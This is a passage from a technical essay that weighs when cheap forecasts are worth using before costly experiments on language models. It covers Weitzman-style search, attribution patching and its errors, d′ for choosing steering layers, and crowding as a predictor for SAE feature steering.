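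Being allowed to choose an option without inspecting it can also change which one to inspect first. In Doval's example, a student has places at two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 (with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼), school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and a visit to either costs 0.25. The reservation prices are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under Weitzman's rule the student would visit A first. But a student who may enrol without visiting should start with B, and take A unseen if B turns out to be worth 0. That plan is worth 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for starting with A. A developer with one safe improvement and one gamble could likewise test the gamble and keep the safe change as an untested fallback.

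With a third school, the best school to visit second depends on what the first visit revealed, so no fixed ranking works. Doval finds conditions under which Weitzman's order is still optimal. One is that all the boxes have the same opening cost and the same average reward, and any two differ only in how widely their rewards spread around that average.

### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows p, s, t or B exactly, but rough guesses are enough for many decisions. When a run costs $1, the forecast can't recover its cost, whatever s and t are. When a run costs $100 and t is 0.8, the forecast is worth making for any s above 0.21, which is barely higher than the s you would get by rejecting four candidates in five at random.

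The guess for s matters a lot near the break-even point. If a run costs $30, s has to be at least 0.79 to break even. A developer who assumes 0.8 expects to gain about $1 per candidate, but if s is actually 0.5, following the forecast loses $28. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Ades (2004) notes their growing interest in value-of-information calculations, partly as a way to test how sensitive a decision is to its inputs.

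Overestimating s is a bigger problem than being unsure of it. The formula is linear in s, so a developer who thinks s is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 should decide as if it were 0.8. Overestimating s, however, leads to losses that a developer who always follows the forecast will never see, because they never run the rejected candidates. One remedy is to run a tenth of the rejected candidates anyway. If a run costs $100, each of these checks loses $73 on average, which lowers the gain from forecasting from $53 to about $48 per candidate.

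The benefit B may be harder to estimate than the probabilities, because estimating it means expressing side effects and money in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer discuss a clinic director who must choose between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. The director can ask how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for the side effects, and subtract that margin from its cure rate. Similarly, a developer could ask how large a fall in sycophancy would make up for a one-point fall in maths accuracy. Raiffa and Schlaifer defend such judgements, which can seem arbitrary, as better than statisticians' usual practice of treating .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe".

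With a good simulator, researchers can measure the value of information directly. In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated market that was about to crash and a choice between making indebted investors sell early and posting a standing offer to buy. The simulator then ran both interventions, which showed exactly how much a wrong choice had lost. Over 24 simulated markets, one agent lost 8.9 units on average when it had only observed the market, and 3.8 when it could first experiment on a laboratory copy. The experiments were therefore worth about 5.1 units per decision, though the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 9.5. This figure does not subtract the resources the experiments used, so experimenting was worthwhile only if those resources were worth less than about 5.1 units per decision.

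### Understanding that carries over

A forecast may also teach the developer something that helps with later decisions, such as which layers of the model are involved in sycophancy. Let V be the value of that lesson. But a run teaches something too, worth W, say, and a developer who obeys a veto goes without it. Forecasting first now wins when

(C − W)[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t] > p(1 − s)B + c − V

The value of what we learn from the run, W, reduces its effective cost, and the value of what we learn from the forecast, V, does the same for the forecast. For a $30 run, forecasting was ahead by about $1 before counting these values. If W is $5 and V is $2, running without a forecast is ahead by 50 cents.

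V and W are even harder to guess than the other inputs, because the value of one piece of knowledge depends on what else the developer knows. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both unknowns exactly is worth 29/96, more than the sum of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96, because a company that knows both can never lose money. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out learning about one box from another. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still give the best order for a large class of learning rules. A developer who learns by a rule in that class can keep the queue and recalculate the prices after each result.

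If V is greater than c, the forecast is worth making however little a run costs, but that alone isn't a reason to act on it. When a run costs $1, the developer should make the forecast, learn what they can from it, and then run the candidate even if the forecast is unfavorable.

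## Ranking many possible edits to a model's internals

Trying every candidate edit is good advice when each costs $1 to try, unless there are too many of them. A developer can test edits to every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, or to every pair of heads, without needing a forecast. (An attention head is a component that copies information from one token's position to another's.) The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 102,400 places to edit the output of a single head. If a trial takes a twentieth of a second on a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour, trying them all takes 85 minutes and costs less than $4. The 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and trying every pair, with both heads edited at every position, takes about seven hours and costs $18.

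But the 102,400 places form 5.2 billion pairs. Trying every pair on one prompt would take the chip eight years and cost about $180,000. Editing smaller components also raises the count. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion places to edit a single neuron in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Ten runs for a thousand candidates

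Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate edits but can run only ten, and the true effects follow a normal distribution. If the developer picks ten at random, the best of them will have an effect about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, on average.

Now give the developer a forecast whose correlation with the true effects is 0.3. This is a weak forecast, which accounts for only 9% of the variation. If F is the forecast, also in standard deviations, a candidate's true effect is

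T = 0.3F + 0.95e

where e is everything the forecast misses. The ten candidates with the best forecasts have an average F of about 2.64, so their true effects average 0.3 × 2.64, or 0.79. They still differ a lot in e, and the best of the ten comes out about 1.5 above that average. Screening therefore finds an effect of about 2.3. Matching that with random picks takes about 50 runs.

Running all 1,000 candidates finds a larger effect (3.2) than screening does. The ten runs include the best candidate only about 8% of the time. The table shows the average best effect for other numbers of runs and other forecasts.

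| Runs | Random picks | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The other 990 runs add a little under one standard deviation of effect. If each is a steering run that costs 42 cents, they are worth buying when a standard deviation is worth more than about $430 to the developer. If each is a pass over an agent benchmark that costs $500, a standard deviation would have to be worth more than about $510,000.

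All this assumes that a run measures the effect exactly. Suppose instead that the noise in each score is as large as the spread of the true effects. A developer who runs all 1,000 candidates once and keeps the one with the highest score gets a true effect of only 2.3 on average. Spending the same 1,000 runs on the 100 candidates with the highest forecasts, ten runs each, gives 2.8. So when runs are noisy, even a weak forecast can help a developer who has enough runs to test every candidate.

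### Activation patching and a shortcut

For edits to a model's internals, researchers have a forecast that needs hardly any computing. It predicts the result of a particular kind of direct run, activation patching. (The technique has several other names, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among them.)

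Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The output measure is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves every activation, then runs the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation with its saved clean value. The later layers run from there, and the researcher checks how far the logit difference has moved towards "Mary".

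Repeating this at each place in the model shows where the information about who gave the bag is stored. In the early layers, the information is at the second mention of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A developer could do the same for sycophancy, using one prompt in which the user hints at a wrong answer and another without the hint.

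Every place needs its own run, and in 2023 Nanda proposed a way to estimate all of them at once, called attribution patching. It starts with an ordinary run on each prompt, saving the activations a_clean and a_corrupted. Next comes a backward pass on the corrupted prompt, the same calculation that training uses, except that here it gives the slope of the output measure M with respect to each activation and not each weight. The predicted effect of a patch is the change in the activation times that slope:

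predicted effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Suppose a head's output at some position is (1.5, 0.2) on the clean prompt and (1.0, 0.4) on the corrupted one. The patch would raise the first number by 0.5 and lower the second by 0.2. If M rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and by 1 for each unit of the second, the predicted effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many places are scored. A backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000-fold. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also used the same three passes to score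 the connections between components.

Nanda offered the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test by actually patching the highest-scoring candidates. It matters most that the forecast doesn't miss important candidates, as is also true when there is only one candidate and running it takes little compute.

### What a straight line misses

Attribution patching replaces the rest of the network with a linear approximation based on its slope at the starting point, which works for small changes. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single attention heads but bad for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, because patching the residual stream changes so much at once.

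Kramár and colleagues describe two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. One is saturation. An attention head computes how much attention to pay to each token with a function that flattens out at both ends. If only one token's score x varies, the attention it gets is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 8 this is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If a patch moves x to −2, a linear estimate from that slope gives a fall of about 0.003. Attention actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the estimate is too small by a factor of more than 200.

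Forecasts can also be wrong because of cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes it −0.999, so the predicted total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

Their improved version, AtP\*, deals with part of this. For the activations that feed into the attention function, it computes that function exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only after that. This takes less computing than two more forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the slope that runs through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. If the cancelling effect ran through the blocked layer, the component's score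 goes up in that repetition. These extra passes take very little computing compared with millions of runs. In tests on models up to Pythia-12B, plain attribution patching already beat the other fast methods tested, and AtP\* did better still.

Neither version solves the problem of pairs. With a straight line, the predicted effect of editing A and B together is the effect of A plus the effect of B. Suppose two heads supply the same information and the later layers need only one of them. Switching off either head does nothing, so a forecast that adds the two effects predicts that switching off both does nothing, when in fact the information disappears. The missing part, to a first approximation, is

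δ_Aᵀ H_AB δ_B

where δ_A and δ_B are the two changes in activation and H_AB describes how the slope at one place changes when the activation at the other does. Attribution patching can rank all 5.2 billion pairs almost for free, but it ranks them as if this term were zero. The pairs that a developer would most want to discover, because testing the heads one at a time doesn't reveal them, are the ones it gets wrong.

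### How accurate the scores are

In the most thorough recent test, *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of the real effects.

The ranking was more accurate than those errors suggest. Zhang and Wang report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs. Their lowest τ, 0.35, means that two components picked at random are in the right order about 68% of the time. Their highest, 0.72, means 86%. If effects were normally distributed, these values would correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.9 in the screening sum, and ten runs out of 1,000 would find effects of 2.7 and 3.2 respectively. The τ of 0.72 is for Gemma-2-2B recalling facts,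 a task on which the error for the top five components was 52%. That error is acceptable if the forecasts are only used to choose what to run next.

A ranking that is good overall can still misplace an important component. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names. It has the seventh-largest real effect on the John and Mary task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Researchers usually attribute this task to about 20 heads, and someone who ran the real intervention on only the top 20 in the ranking would have missed this one.

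Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to a patch, and much less to the component itself. The bend over the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own, and knowing one told them almost nothing about the other. They therefore estimate it directly. If δ is the change in activation and H describes how the slope changes along the way, the corrected forecast is

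predicted effect + ½ δᵀHδ

which requires a second backward pass for each component. For larger changes they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the error for the top five components.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
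| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works very well on names but barely helps on facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for even a curved approximation to be accurate.

A correction that is large relative to the original forecast is also a sign that the forecast may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting a score if its correction is more than 0.3 times the size of the score. For the misplaced head in GPT-2 the ratio was 1.32, and correcting the score moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M the rule flagged 89% of the components whose error was above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had such an error. That many false alarms is acceptable when a flag leads to one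 more backward pass, but less so when it leads to a run that takes much more compute.

Attribution patching can also fail altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied it to π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.097, which is indistinguishable from zero. For instruction changes involving directions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but real patching gave a negative effect. With a correlation of 0.1, ten runs chosen by the ranking find an effect of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for ten random picks. If the true correlation is zero, the ranking is no better than random. A developer with an unfamiliar kind of model would benefit from running a few dozen random patches before relying on the scores.

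### Mixing forecasts with a few runs

Besides checking the ranking, those runs can help correct the scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. If attribution patching is typically 0.02 too low in a small sample of components, adding 0.02 to all the other scores should bring most of them closer to the true effects.

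The method runs 256 real patches per layer, in layers with up to 14,336 neurons on Gemma-2-9B. It uses some of them on a sample of neurons with high, middling and low scores, and applies the sample's median error as a correction to every neuron it doesn't patch. It uses the rest on the neurons with the largest scores. Compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest scores, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 11% to 24% on two Qwen3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

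The sample used to calculate the correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the neurons with the largest scores, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the name task. Developers would run these same neurons anyway when screening, so screening results are a poor guide to the error in the rest of the list.

The correction helps little in choosing which edits to run, though, because adding the same number to every untested score leaves those candidates in the same order. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B, so there was little left to improve. The correction is more useful for estimating how large the effects are, for instance when adding up the contributions of a whole layer.

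Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts and reusing it to correct forecasts on new ones. For average effects on factual prompts, this cut the error by 75% to 79% without running any patches on the new prompts. But on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Where the correction helped, they estimate that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computing as the earlier measurements used. For a shorter analysis, running more real patches is a better use of the computing.

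### Training a model to predict the outcome

Attribution patching uses a formula to estimate an edit's effect. Another approach is to run many thousands of edits, record the results, and train a model to predict the results of new edits. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using short factual prompts, each followed by a list of permitted answers. In a prompt about Rome, for example, they would replace the activations at one token, across a quarter of the model's layers, with activations from the same prompt about Paris. They then recorded whether the answer changed, and to what.

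Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model under study, Qwen3-8B, to describe the outcome of an edit in a sentence. This predictor received the prompt, the layers, the token and the new activation, which they inserted where a word would normally go. They balanced the data so that about half the edits changed the answer. Otherwise, most edits in the data would have left the answer unchanged, and a predictor could have scored well by always predicting no change.

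The trained copy predicted the whole outcome correctly for 64% of new edits, up from 5% before training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 54% after training on the same data. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two models as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. The same approach did better on edits to the prompt. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the result of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question 83% of the time.

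It's less clear how much the predictor learned about the edits themselves. When Li and colleagues gave it the location of the edit but withheld the new activation, it still got 60% right, so most of the 64% must come from the prompt and the location.

Their published counts for Llama-3.1-8B point the same way. Imagine a lookup table that gives the more common outcome for each kind of token (the subject, the relation, the original answer or another answer) and each quarter of the layers. On whether the answer changes at all, such a table would score about 74 out of 100 on the measure that Li and colleagues use, which gives equal weight to changes and non-changes. Their trained predictor for that model scored 77.5. (The table can't say what the new answer will be, which the predictor often can.)

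Patching an 8-billion-weight model and reading its one-word answer takes one forward pass. Asking another 8-billion-weight model to predict that answer takes at least as much computing, on top of the training and the thousands of real edits that training required. So for this kind of edit, the direct run is more accurate and takes no more computing. A trained predictor could be worth using if the outcome took a lot of work to measure, such as a grade for a long conversation, but Li and colleagues tested only short, fixed answers. They say that such explanations need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

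### Predicting an edit within a stated error

A team at the company Guide Labs has made this kind of forecast part of what it means for a model to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from attributions, scores for how much each part of a model contributes to an output. They require that the scores predict what an edit will do before anyone makes it. If Δℓ is the change in a token's logit that we observe after the edit, and Δ̂ℓ is the change we calculate from the scores alone, the condition they call agreement is

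|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for every edit in some agreed set, where ξ is a tolerance stated in advance. They also require that training has prepared the model for the edits in that set, which is meant to rule out the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues warned about.

By this standard, slopes are a poor basis for an explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that slopes describe the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing something. The errors Zhang and Wang measured support this.

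Still, screening doesn't require predicted and actual effect sizes to agree. A forecast that doubled every effect would fail the agreement condition but rank the candidates perfectly. A developer needs agreement when a decision depends on the size of the effect, such as whether a fix is strong enough to justify its side effects, or whether to ship it without running it first. A rank correlation of 0.9 isn't enough for those decisions, because all the effects could still be half as large as predicted.

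Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, that meets the condition with ξ = 0 for one set of edits. Just before the output, it breaks its activations down into a sum of concepts, thousands of which have human-readable labels, plus a remainder. The last step is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to each token's logit, and a linear forecast of edits to the concepts is exact. If a concept for flattery is active at 0.8 and adds 2.5 to the logit of "brilliant" per unit of activity, it contributes 2.0. Setting the concept to zero lowers that logit by exactly 2.0, and halving it lowers the logit by exactly 1.0.

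The extra layer accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Exact forecasts justify these modest drawbacks if they predict something the developer wants to know.

The guarantee is mostly unhelpful to a developer worried about sycophancy, because it covers only the score of one token after an edit at the last step, and a sycophantic reply is many tokens long, each depending on the ones before. It also doesn't cover the way Madsen and colleagues steer the model. They add a concept's direction to the activations several layers before the output and let its effect build up through the remaining layers. Those layers are not linear, so the sum of concepts no longer predicts the effect. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder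 Steering Side Effects*, faces the same difficulty with SAE features. He uses the linear approximation only to suggest which measurements might predict a side effect, and relies on experiments to show which ones do.

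## Predicting which steering directions will work

No formula gives the exact effect of an edit that passes through several non-linear layers, but a developer can still look for a measurement that has correlated with good steering in past experiments. For steering vectors, d′ has worked well, and Hundia and colleagues used it to choose the layer.

### Calculating d′

Take one layer and its steering vector v, and let μ be the point halfway between the average sycophantic activation and the average non-sycophantic one. Each training activation a then has a position κ along the line that joins these averages:

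κ = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

The factor of 2 puts the sycophantic average at 1 and the other average at −1. If κ⁺ and κ⁻ are the positions of the two groups,

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

The numerator of this fraction is always 2, so a high d′ means that the activations in each group lie close to the group's average.

Suppose a layer has two units. Two sycophantic texts give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 0), and their non-sycophantic partners give (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (0, 1), so v is (4, 0) and μ is (2, 1). The four positions are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The two groups' average positions differ by 2, and each group has a variance of 0.25, so d′ is 2/0.5, or 4. Multiplying every activation by ten would make v ten times longer but leave d′ at 4.

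### Fifteen runs instead of 110

Hundia and colleagues tested d′ on three models and five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, preferring small immediate rewards, resisting being switched off, and accepting correction. For each of the 15 combinations, they calculated how much of the full sweep's improvement a shorter search would have found:

(accuracy at the selected layer − accuracy without steering) / (best accuracy − accuracy without steering)

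"Accuracy" here is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the improvement. Trying the top three layers takes 15 runs and recovered a median of 97%.

The results varied a lot around that median. In seven of the 15 combinations, the top three layers did as well as the full sweep, but in five they recovered at most three quarters of the improvement. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, for example, they raised hallucination from 32% to 76%, while the full sweep reached 96%. It's unclear how much of the success is due to d′. On the other two models, the best layer was between 11 and 18 for every behaviour but one, so a developer who tried three layers from that range might have done about as well. Hundia and colleagues compared d′ with the full sweep but not with this simple rule.

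Screening saves 95 runs, but its top three layers fell an average of 4.5 percentage points short of the best layer across the 15 combinations. The median shortfall was only 2 points, but the average is the right figure for an expected loss. Whether the saving is worth that loss depends on the price of a run. Hundia and colleagues allowed five hours on one chip for each model, behaviour and method, which at $2.50 an hour comes to about 11 cents per run. At 10 cents a run, screening saves $9.50, so it is worthwhile if the developer values a percentage point of steering at less than about $2. If people grade the answers and a run costs $50, screening saves $4,750, and the threshold rises to about $1,050. Most developers with a real use for the vector would run the full sweep at 10 cents.

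Human grading is more likely when the model answers in free text. For free-text answers, the result depends on which activations are used to build the steering vector. The table gives the median improvement recovered and the highest d′ for any combination of model, behaviour and layer.

| Activations used | Top layer | Best of top three | Highest d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% | 10.0 |
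| Free text: average over the answer | 89% | 100% | 6.9 |
| Free text: last token before the answer | 80% | 99% | 29.3 |
| Free text: last token of the answer | 33% | 90% | 4.0 |

Averaging over the whole answer worked best and is also the most common method. With only the last token, d′ was highest between layers 24 and 30 for three behaviours on Qwen3.5-9B, but the best layers for steering were between 14 and 18.

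Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering had worked on a single answer. They fed the steered answer back through the unsteered model, calculated its position κ, and predicted that the answer showed the behaviour if κ was positive. This method still requires running the steered model, but it could replace the grading, which is most of the cost of a $50 run. They scored the predictions with a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In multiple choice, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the three behaviours with a d′ of 5 or more. For sycophancy and resisting shutdown, whose d′ was at most 2.5, it was between −0.07 and 0.30.

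The method failed in free text. Agreement was near chance for most combinations, and in nearly all the apparent successes every steered answer showed the behaviour, which left no differences to predict. This was true even when d′ was high. With vectors from the last token before the answer, d′ for sycophancy was at least 14 on every model, but the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.13. A developer can therefore use d′ to decide which layers to run, but still has to grade the answers.

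### Choosing between behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, deception and imitating Marie Curie. Across these behaviours, the separation between the positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the score that GPT-4.1 gave the steered answers. With only 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one.

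Hundia and colleagues use their measurements to rank layers for one behaviour, while Bas and Novak use theirs to rank different behaviours at the 15th layer. A measurement could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, so the two findings need not contradict each other.

But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also ranked behaviours at one layer, and there d′ worked. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. So did behaviours with high directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between v and the difference within each pair of texts. (In the two-unit example, the differences are (2, 2) and (6, −2), their similarities to v are 0.71 and 0.95, and the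 agreement is 0.83.)

Another possible explanation is that Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the spread. That probably isn't enough either, because in Braun's data the raw activation differences also tended to be larger for the behaviours that steered well. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured. They describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts show the trait, which would not measure the network's internals.

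The kind of answer each study measured may explain more. Braun measured how steering changed the scores of two answer tokens, while Bas and Novak had a model grade free text. Hundia and colleagues' results cover both kinds and allow a rough comparison. The table gives the highest d′ as a range across the three models, and the improvement at the best layer as an average over them, in percentage points. The free-text columns are for vectors averaged over the whole answer.

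| Behaviour | d′, multiple choice | Improvement | d′, free text | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 7.6–10.0 | 55 | 4.2–6.3 | 61 |
| Accepting correction | 5.0–6.0 | 40 | 1.6–3.4 | 42 |
| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 49 | 1.7–3.1 | 72 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 13 | 4.0–6.9 | 51 |
| Resisting shutdown | 1.7–1.9 | 27 | 1.2–2.6 | 45 |

In multiple choice, the three behaviours with a high d′ improved most, as expected from Braun's results. In free text, d′ was hardly related to improvement, and hallucination improved most despite a low d′. Five behaviours are too few to be conclusive, but the results fit both of the other studies. On this evidence, d′ is reasonable for choosing a layer in either setting, but it is a poor guide to which behaviours are worth steering in free text.

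The choice of steering strength may also have hidden a link between a behaviour's separation and how well steering works. Bas and Novak found that a trait's score rises with steering strength, peaks at a low or moderate strength, and then falls as the text breaks down. If they added the vectors at their original lengths, a behaviour with a large separation was steered more strongly at the same α and could have passed its peak sooner.

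In Bas and Novak's study, the type of behaviour is a simpler predictor of whether steering will work. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. On public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change the manner of an answer but can't supply facts, such as those of Marie Curie's life. They steered at only one layer, so another layer might narrow the gap.

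Braun gives another forecast that takes few runs. If one method of building a steering vector fails on a behaviour, other methods are unlikely to help much. He built vectors in seven ways, for example with and without instructions or worked examples in the training prompts. The vectors for one behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, but the same behaviours were mostly easy or hard to steer whichever method he used. Even when the average effect is good, steering can still fail on individual questions. It moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

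### How hard to push an SAE feature

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of directions at each layer, and each may need a different strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define the force a feature needs as the smallest strength that produces a given change:

α\* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

Here B(α) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses at strength α. Finding α\* directly means running the prompts at each of eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, which requires up to 800 answers per feature.

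Their forecast uses only the SAE's weights, so it doesn't require running the model. It measures how crowded a feature is by averaging the cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. Crowded features need less force to steer, probably because steering them also pushes their neighbours. If a neighbour has a similarity of 0.3, moving the activations 10 units along the feature's direction also moves them 3 units along the neighbour's. When the neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the effect. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times more aligned with the general refusal direction than the neighbours of features that were difficult to steer.

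| Model and layer | Depth in the network | Rank correlation between crowding and force |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.327 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.220 |

The deepest layers were the most problematic. At layer 36 of the larger Gemma model, 46% of the features never reached the threshold, and the correlation covers only the rest. At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, steering made the text incoherent and the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, crowding was no use for ranking the responsive features, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere.

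Crowding is almost useless for predicting what steering strength to use. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict it from crowding and two other measurements, R² on new features was between −0.70 and 0.07, where zero is no better than guessing the average for every feature. The predictions were poor partly because they tried so few strengths. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so a developer could start at 3 for all of them.

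The ranking is more useful when there are many features to choose from. By the earlier screening calculation, a correlation of 0.5 makes ten screened runs better than 100 random ones. On a wider SAE for Gemma-2-2B, crowding also predicted the force needed better than a small direct test did. Its correlation with the force was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1, which takes 100 answers per feature to measure.

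These figures come from features that had already passed two filters. Khan and colleagues kept the 300 features that were most active on safety-related prompts compared with neutral text. They then switched each one on and discarded those that barely changed the output, which left 75 or 100 features for the Gemma models. The second filter is itself an intervention, so a developer copying the method must first intervene on every shortlisted feature. It is unknown whether crowding would rank the features in an unfiltered dictionary, or whether it works for behaviours other than refusal.

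### Which features disturb the others

Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. Duan measured them for 300 SAE features in each of four settings, each consisting of one model and its SAEs. He added every feature at the same strength in a range of contexts and recorded its stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the feature pushes the output scores in the same direction across contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

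He then trained a linear model to predict both from measurements taken before steering. He tested it as a screening tool by comparing unseen features with good predicted results against unseen features with bad ones, on new text. The table lists the best single predictor of a side effect in each setting and the statistically significant improvements.

| Setting | Best single predictor | Rank correlation | What screening improved |
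|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | 0.47 | Stability, and 13% less collateral |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output scores | 0.39 | Stability only |
| Gemma-2-2B | Size of the feature's input weights | 0.35 | 4% less collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on output scores | 0.46 | 26% less collateral |

The correlation for Gemma-2-2B is with stability, and the others are with the number of later features that moved. No single measurement works everywhere, so a developer can't reuse one model's best predictor on another. Results also changed with SAE width on the same model. When Duan replaced Llama's 32,000-feature SAEs with 128,000-feature ones, side effects remained predictable, but screening improved stability and no longer reduced collateral.

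A developer therefore has to steer a sample of features directly, train the predictor on the results, and repeat this after changing the model or the SAE. The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because someone without a forecast would pick features at random, not the ones predicted to do worst. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to do well had 9% less collateral than random ones, which could be due to chance, but they were clearly more stable. Duan measured side effects as changes in activations, so a feature with large side effects by this measure may have little visible effect on the text.

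### Are easily steered features messier?

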